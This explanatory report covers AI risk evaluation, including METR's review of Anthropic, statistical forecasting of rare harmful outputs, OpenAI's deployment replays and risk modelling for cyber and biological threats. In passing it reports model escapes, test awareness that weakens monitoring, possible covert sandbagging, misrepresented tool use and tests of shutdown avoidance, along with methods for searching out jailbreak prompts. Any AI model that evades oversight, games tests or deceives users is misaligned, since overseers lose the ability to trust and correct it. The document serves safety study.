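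Outsiders still can't check METR's answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR published a list of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but must trust METR's interpretation of it.

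METR's conclusion about the July models appeared 113 days after the coverage date. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

### Meeting the threshold in November

On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy allows Anthropic to act on expected as well as observed progress.

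Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before its planned stock market listing. The campaign group Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious research into protecting models from the best-resourced attackers. It also calls for full logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic's internal red-teaming would have to be better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to report them. Risk reports must cover progress on these measures and go to at least one outside reviewer.

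Anthropic would not automatically have to halt development. Its firmest commitment to delay applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. OpenAI and Google were both releasing powerful new models that autumn, so such evidence would have been hard to find.

The wording also leaves it unclear when outside review becomes mandatory. The general rule requires review when a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, but the company reached its November decision without naming such a model. Read narrowly, the rule could delay mandatory review until a specific model qualifies, even though the threshold is meant to give advance warning. Anthropic's next full report is due by mid-February 2027.

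### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would apply safety cases earlier, before a developer continues a frontier training run.

A safety case for training must make claims about a model that does not yet exist. A developer can extrapolate from earlier versions of the model, but its abilities may increase suddenly. The developer can make firmer claims about the model's surroundings, such as that the model has no route to the internet and that staff can stop the run quickly. Incidents can test these claims. If a safety case had claimed that staff would stop a run within 30 minutes of an alert, the slow response to the escape at OpenAI on 20 September would have refuted that claim, and the company would have known which part of the argument to fix.

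Long arguments can also give a false sense of security. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Reviewers who approve each claim separately could miss this. They could also miss a single cause that would make several claims fail together, as strong covert capabilities would in Anthropic's argument.

### Evaluators inside the companies

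METR's deeper access in the autumn was a step towards a more permanent arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR is also one of the four groups that began embedded assessments at OpenAI in November.

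Embedded evaluators can look for evidence a company did not think to include in its report. This could help, since staff found the fourth cybersecurity incident only because they were collecting transcripts for an outsider. An evaluator who is present all year can also examine an internal model while staff are using it, instead of months later.

Giving reviewers access to a company makes their independence harder to judge. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has acknowledged that it needs good relations with the developers it examines, and a team that works alongside employees every day may come to share their assumptions. As a partial safeguard, METR has the right to disclose when Anthropic has redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is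 in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second team could check METR's results by rerunning such tests.

Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at frontier companies. For now, the evaluators can tell the public that Anthropic's rating is wrong, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead.

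## Forecasting rare model behaviour from small tests

Anthropic's risk reports express the chance of hidden misalignment in words such as "very unlikely", because nobody can measure it directly. For some narrower behaviours, researchers have tried to calculate the probability of failures too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Testers can therefore estimate the probability that each prompt causes a failure, and use the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen when people send far more prompts.

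### From the closest calls to a forecast

Testers start by choosing a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and a set of prompts like those people will send. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that an answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers and counting how many show it. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate *p* by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

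These probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

A riskier prompt has a higher score. A probability of 1 in a million gives −2.63, and a probability of one half gives 0.37.

The forecast uses only the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Under fairly general conditions they follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share then falls along a straight line:

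ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, *a* is the slope of the line (a negative number) and *b* is its intercept. Testers find *a* and *b* by ordinary regression. Among *n* prompts, the riskiest should score near the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast:

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

*Q*(*n*) is the forecast score of the riskiest prompt among *n*. Its elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−*Q*(*n*))).

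Suppose a company tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million and the tenth highest is 1 in 100 million. To keep the arithmetic short, draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten, and treat them as the levels that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 prompts exceed. The slope *a* is then about −8.0 and the intercept *b* about −27.9. For a million prompts, ln *n* is about 13.8, so

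*Q* = −(13.8 − 27.9) / (−8.0) ≈ −1.76

and the riskiest prompt has an elicitation probability of about 0.3%.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 (forecast) |

If the testers had sampled one answer per prompt, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. They could have used the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the average failure rate, but they would have had no warning about the riskiest prompt. A user who sent that prompt 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

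Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast two other quantities. One is the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The other is aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if people send every prompt once. In the example, aggregate risk over a million prompts is between 2% and 3%. That is several times the risk from the worst prompt, because the risks from many slightly less risky prompts add up.

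Small errors in the test can cause large errors in the forecast. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 400,000, the forecast for a million prompts would have been 1 in 84. If it had been 1 in 2.5 million, the forecast would have been 1 in 1,900. Fitting ten points makes the result steadier, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity as a limitation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

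In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The researchers measured the probability that each prompt would draw a particular harmful sentence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the forecast with the true value. As a simpler baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to the negative logarithms of all the probabilities, not just the ten highest.

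The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: riskiest prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
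| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a set level | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The extreme value method did better than the baseline throughout, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the rest must have missed by far more. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced its average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline barely improved. The extreme value method also underestimated the riskiest prompt less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

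In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of the dangerous information, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know than whether the model produces one exact sentence. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The error was a factor of about 3 when they instead assumed that the riskiest prompt in use would be no worse than the riskiest in the test.

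The misaligned choices in the table come from multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself out of a company's systems. The researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and looked for the prompt most likely to produce a bad choice. The errors for the riskiest prompt are small, probably partly because the probabilities were much larger to begin with. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does in a real task.

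None of these forecasts extended more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a larger extrapolation would have required millions or billions of prompts. A company that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion conversations a day would have to extrapolate by six orders of magnitude for the first day alone.

### Kinds of prompt that a small test leaves out

The straight line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test. Suppose that 1 in 20,000 prompts is in a language where the model's safety training works badly, and that each of these has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 5% chance of including one, while a million prompts in use would include about 50. The company in the earlier example would forecast a 0.3% chance of a harmful answer for its riskiest prompt, when the true chance would be 50%.

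In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on real prompts. They took conversations marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast this chance for the riskiest of 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the extrapolation was only about eightfold.

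Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same generator. Real traffic mixes many more kinds of request, which may explain why the method did much worse on it. The line can also bend for other reasons. The forecast will be too low if high scores are more common than the Gumbel pattern implies, and too high if they are less common.

Better statistics can't solve this problem when common prompts contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned small models so that forecasts from a few prompts would match the results on many. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The training needs a safeguard against making the model worse. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, an early version of the training made the forecast more accurate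 partly by worsening the model, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

### People who search for the worst prompt

Attackers search for prompts that work rather than picking them at random. On the line in the earlier example, a prompt that turns up once in a trillion would work about 35% of the time. The company could ignore that prompt if users only found prompts by chance, but someone who keeps adjusting a prompt to get a better result might reach it in an afternoon.

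Innocent rewording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer a harmful request. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about demeaning someone, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in 200 billion chance of answering the original wording harmfully, and about a 1 in 670 chance for the worst rephrasing. Sampling more replies to the same request also reveals more harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the original requests harmfully when the researchers took its single most likely reply, and 74% harmfully at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

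Testers can also search for failures and then work out how likely each one was. The standard technique is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers far more often, then gave each harmful answer less weight to correct for this. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 in the copy and 1 in 10,000 in the original. Each appearance then counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples from the copy, the testers would see about 50 such answers, which add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced none in 500 samples.

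This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it doesn't require guessing the exact wording of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts, with good results. But they had split the rephrasings at random, so most of the new prompts were variants of ones already in the test, and the new set was little more than twice the size of the test set. An outside evaluator would also need access to the model's weights to use this method.

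*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early step using much simpler systems. Wu and Hilton took models with one, two and four layers and estimated how often random text of a certain type would make each model choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

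Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which looked for inputs that produced the word, with methods based on activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a word. The better activation method split each set of activations into two parts and assumed that the parts varied independently. It then paired every first part with every second part, so 65,000 observations could in principle stand in for about 4.3 billion. Importance sampling was more accurate than the activation methods, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling only works if the search succeeds. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, although the probability of that output is easy to estimate.

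*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up, makes the ranking less clear. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero, while the activation method tended to give estimates that were too high. The earlier comparison had corrected each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a reviewer would not have. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. For a catastrophic risk, it is usually safer to overestimate the probability than to underestimate it.

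Other recent work applies similar techniques to commercial models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which questions a model tends to get wrong, samples those more heavily, and corrects for the oversampling. The method measured error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) automate the search with a program that starts with random prompts, keeps the ones with the worst results, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, a prompt that survives six stages belongs to the worst one in a million.

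Keeping count in this way is an advance on ordinary red-teaming, which finds failures without estimating their probability. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the model's internals. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked only for answers that ran on far too long or repeated themselves, which a program can score automatically. The starting prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use.

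### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to make its test prompts as realistic as possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write that reply instead. Another model then grades the new replies to predict rates of misbehaviour, which the company can compare with the real rates if it releases the model.

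The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use, across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use. Across the releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

Replays were most useful when behaviour changed. In categories that OpenAI could also assess with its usual tests, replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The usual tests, which reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got the direction right 54% of the time. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its safety overview still cited better behaviour on difficult requests drawn from real use. That result is good evidence about those requests,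 but the replay study suggests that it may be weak evidence of whether misbehaviour will become more common overall.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate, on average, as using replays, because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI says it has since addressed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

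Every forecast so far has required someone to name the behaviour in advance, because nobody can estimate an elicitation probability for a failure they haven't thought of. Replays relax this requirement, since an automated auditor can read the new replies and look for unfamiliar problems. OpenAI found in retrospect that its auditor would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. That is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and an auditor would have much less evidence if the behaviour appeared in a single reply.

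The method's main weakness is still that it can miss rare failures. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues put the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The researchers suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They add that this would still miss dangers that arise only when a new model can do things nobody asked of the old one.

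Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this exercise with public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Using the public prompts, they still identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the ten highest scores are too low, so the line starts in the wrong place. The UK institute had a similar problem when it replayed the attack by Claude Mythos 5.

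Williams and colleagues measured how much difference realistic prompts make. They showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. The monitors also flagged such reasoning as having affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays.

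For ordinary chat, these results make replays more trustworthy than artificial tests. Agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model take these actions for real could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The company used this setup to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in internal use, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

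Graders find some kinds of deception by reading the model's reasoning, and that evidence is becoming weaker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes the evaluation group Apollo as saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised tests. OpenAI said that if the model covertly tried to do badly on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A forecast based on such results would have the same weakness, even if the fitted line matched them closely.

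### Using a forecast in a release review

Reviewers could use a forecast to decide how widely to release a model. Suppose the company in the earlier example will not accept a prompt that works more than 1% of the time. Its forecast reaches that level at about 6.6 million prompts. If the reviewers allow for a tenfold error, which would have covered most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, they would need to stop at about 260,000 prompts, where the forecast reaches 0.1%. The company could open the model to a small group, add their prompts to the test and make a new forecast before admitting more people. For monitoring after release, Jones and colleagues similarly propose tracking the highest elicitation probability so far as a measure of how close the model is to a failure.

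A bad result is more informative than a good one, as with the tests that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Untested kinds of prompt, determined attackers and test awareness all tend to make the true risk higher than the forecast, and a reviewer cannot detect any of them from the ten scores that the forecast uses. After a low forecast, a reviewer would still want evidence that experts had tried to find worse prompts and failed.

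OpenAI reports using replays in this way, at least in part. In June 2026, it wrote that replays had already revealed blind spots in its other tests and informed its decisions about safeguards and deployment, and that it expected them to play a larger role. It did not say which decisions the replays had changed. Most of the team behind the extreme value method worked at Anthropic, but their paper presents the method as a tool for developers and does not describe a release that depended on it.

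## Estimating the probability of events that have never happened

Replays and extreme value forecasts need some sign of a behaviour to work from, and there is none for an AI-assisted epidemic. Engineers who design reactors and airliners have a similar problem, because the worst accidents are too rare for them to estimate the frequency from past cases. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller events whose frequencies they can estimate and then combines those estimates.

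### How nuclear power and aviation assess rare accidents

Analysts first list scenarios, each starting with one event, such as a reactor losing its outside power supply. They then draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety measure could work or fail. The table shows the worst branch of one tree, with invented figures.

| Event | Chance | Frequency of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 1 in 10 a year | Once in 10 years |
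| The backup generators fail to start | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Staff fail to restore power in time | 1 in 10 | Once in 100,000 years |
| The containment building fails | 1 in 10 | Once in 1 million years |

If such a release had a 1 in 10 chance of killing a particular neighbour, this branch would add 1 in 10 million to that person's yearly risk of death. Analysts do the same calculation for fires, burst pipes and earthquakes, and add up the results. They can estimate the total without waiting for a release to happen, because the figures for individual parts come from maintenance records and tests.

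Regulators compare the total with a limit. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means making improvements until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

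Suppose 10,000 neighbours each face a risk of 2 in a million a year. Over 30 years, the plant would kill 0.6 people on average. A change that halved the risk would save an average of 0.3 lives, worth £600,000 at £2 million a life. The operator would probably have to make the change if it cost £1 million, but not if it cost £100 million.

Under American aviation rules, whose limit looks stricter, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to support that figure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers rely on redundancy instead of such a test. If three independent systems can each keep the aircraft flying, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail together once in a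 billion hours.

That calculation is wrong if a single cause can disable all the systems. A fault that disabled all three once in 100,000 hours would make the aircraft's failure rate 10,000 times the limit. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

AI reviewers can borrow the method, but they lack much of the evidence behind it. Maintenance records help engineers estimate how often a generator will fail, but there are no comparable records for terrorist attacks, and an attacker who meets a strong defence will look for a weaker one. Test results may also be less reliable for a model than for a generator, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better during the test.

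### Bayesian networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks

The method is relatively well suited to hacking, because companies and police forces have recorded many ordinary attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds. They object that AI companies, in their current thresholds, treat risk as yes-or-no and rely on undefined words such as "meaningful".

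A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node is a variable with two or more possible states, such as an email filter that can be weak or strong. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's states. The output could be the probabilities that risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and the network recalculates them when new evidence arrives.

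Take an attack with four steps. A criminal group must enter a power company's network, gain an administrator's rights, reach the control systems and disrupt them. If each step succeeds 10% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the whole attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Now suppose an AI model raises two of the steps to 30%:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009

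The model tripled the chance of success at two steps and didn't change the others, which makes overall success nine times as likely. A reviewer who tested each skill separately could easily miss the size of this effect.

A network adds the connection between the steps. One node might represent the model's hacking skill, and experts might think there is a 40% chance that it is high enough to produce the 30% figures. The overall chance of success is then 4.2 in 10,000. Averaging each step separately would give only 3.2 in 10,000, because it would ignore that high skill makes both steps easier. If a new test raised the chance of high skill to 90%, the overall chance of success would rise to 8.2 in 10,000. The network can also be used to reason backwards from an outcome. If an attack using the model succeeded, the probability that its skill was high would rise from 40% to about 86%.

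When data are scarce, experts estimate the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as equivalent to a certain number of observations. If an expert gives a step a 10% chance of success, and that estimate is weighted as 20 observations, it counts as two successes in 20 attempts. If researchers then record 16 successes in 80 real attempts, the combined estimate is 18 in 100. For phishing, Jackson and colleagues cite such data from an experiment in which automated, personalised emails got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. If nobody has ever attempted a step, there are no data to change the expert's estimate.

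Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose each of the four estimates has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. Some errors will cancel out if they are independent, but if the experts share a misconception, such as underrating attackers in general, every estimate will be wrong in the same direction.

| | Best estimate | 90% range, independent errors | 90% range, shared error |
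|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625 |
| With AI | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 280 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 70 |

Even if the errors were independent, a reviewer whose limit was 1 in 2,000 could not be sure that the model had raised the risk above it. If the estimates shared an error, the reviewer could not be sure that the risk was below the limit to begin with. The ninefold increase is more reliable than either probability, because a mistake about the power company's defences would affect both rows alike and cancel out when they are compared.

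Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing but do not calculate a risk from it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to sabotage of large infrastructure and espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. In the paper's example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, and each success does $50 million of damage. The total would be $5 million of damage a year without AI and $45 million with it.

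To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues asked what attackers could achieve with a model that solved tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. For one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates. The researchers then sampled repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

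The AI of 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates of AI's effect diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave lower totals and narrower ranges, but this is not evidence that they knew more. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

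Their method suits familiar crimes better than unprecedented disasters. They favoured scenarios that had often happened before, counted only economic damage, and had no benchmark for skills such as deceiving an employee. They also treated each step as either a success or a failure, so their method can't represent an attack that partly succeeds and then spreads by accident.

### Writers and underwriters

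A network can only include causes that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep finding more. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each kind of event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency combines and publishes the results, and the writers start on another story.

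The underlying model sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those nobody has imagined. Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined group. The estimated risk is the sum of frequency times average loss over all observed and imagined events. The figures below are invented.

| Imagined event | Frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
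|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long regional power cut | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Long failure of a payment network | Once in 500 years | $200 billion | $400 million |
| Engineered epidemic | Once in 10,000 years | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $1.6 billion a year. An analyst who looked only at past events would leave out all three. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who has a 25% chance of thinking of each one. On average, that analyst would count $400 million and miss $1.2 billion.

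They keep underwriters separate from the people who write the stories mainly so that underwriters can be sceptical. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A plot that needs five independent coincidences, each with an even chance, has a 1 in 32 chance of happening, but someone who has spent weeks making it coherent may struggle to believe the chance is so low. Separation should also stop underwriters from discouraging stories whose probability they would not know how to estimate.

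The proposal has a precedent in the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The instructions gave the weight of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Insurers can estimate such losses reasonably well because they know what buildings and medical treatment cost, but the programme didn't ask them how likely the attack was. It is much less clear whether they could estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe, and Carpenter and colleagues present a theoretical model without a trial.

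Their argument that underwriters will correct exaggerated fears also assumes that the underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. The opposite seems at least as likely, since the largest disasters have the fewest precedents. Nobody can price the Atlanta bomb exactly as written, because the chance of that bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero. Underwriters have to decide which similar attacks the story stands for, and a broader category will produce a higher frequency.

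The stories could be useful to a release review even if the underwriters' estimates were poor. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. If several unrelated stories depend on the same unmonitored route into a model, a company can close that route without knowing how likely any of them is. However, attackers could learn from published stories. A misaligned model might also choose actions that its overseers had not written about, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private.

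### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In several studies, people have estimated the probability of a biological catastrophe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, as did 22 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about world events. The specialists then revised their answers under various assumptions about AI.

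| Assumption | Specialists' median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows estimate how much the safeguards help, which is what a release review most needs to know. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. An AI company could not take credit for all of that, because the law would require firms that make DNA to do the screening.

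Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% a year, five times their initial estimate.

A later survey did not support this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels were different, so the forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent, but the result does suggest that people asked to imagine a new ability may predict a bigger change in risk than they would report once the ability existed.

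The median also hides a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A 0.005% risk means at least five expected deaths a year, and a 1% risk means at least 1,000. A reviewer who cares about expected harm should also look at the average, which a few high answers can raise far above the median. If five forecasters said 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median would be 0.3% and the average almost 2.3%.

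Parry and colleagues could check one kind of forecast, because they had asked the panel to predict the results of a laboratory trial before they came out. In the trial, Hong and colleagues gave novices access to AI. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%. The panel had overestimated AI's practical help to novices, while the earlier panel had underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test, so no single correction to their estimates of the probability of an epidemic is obvious.

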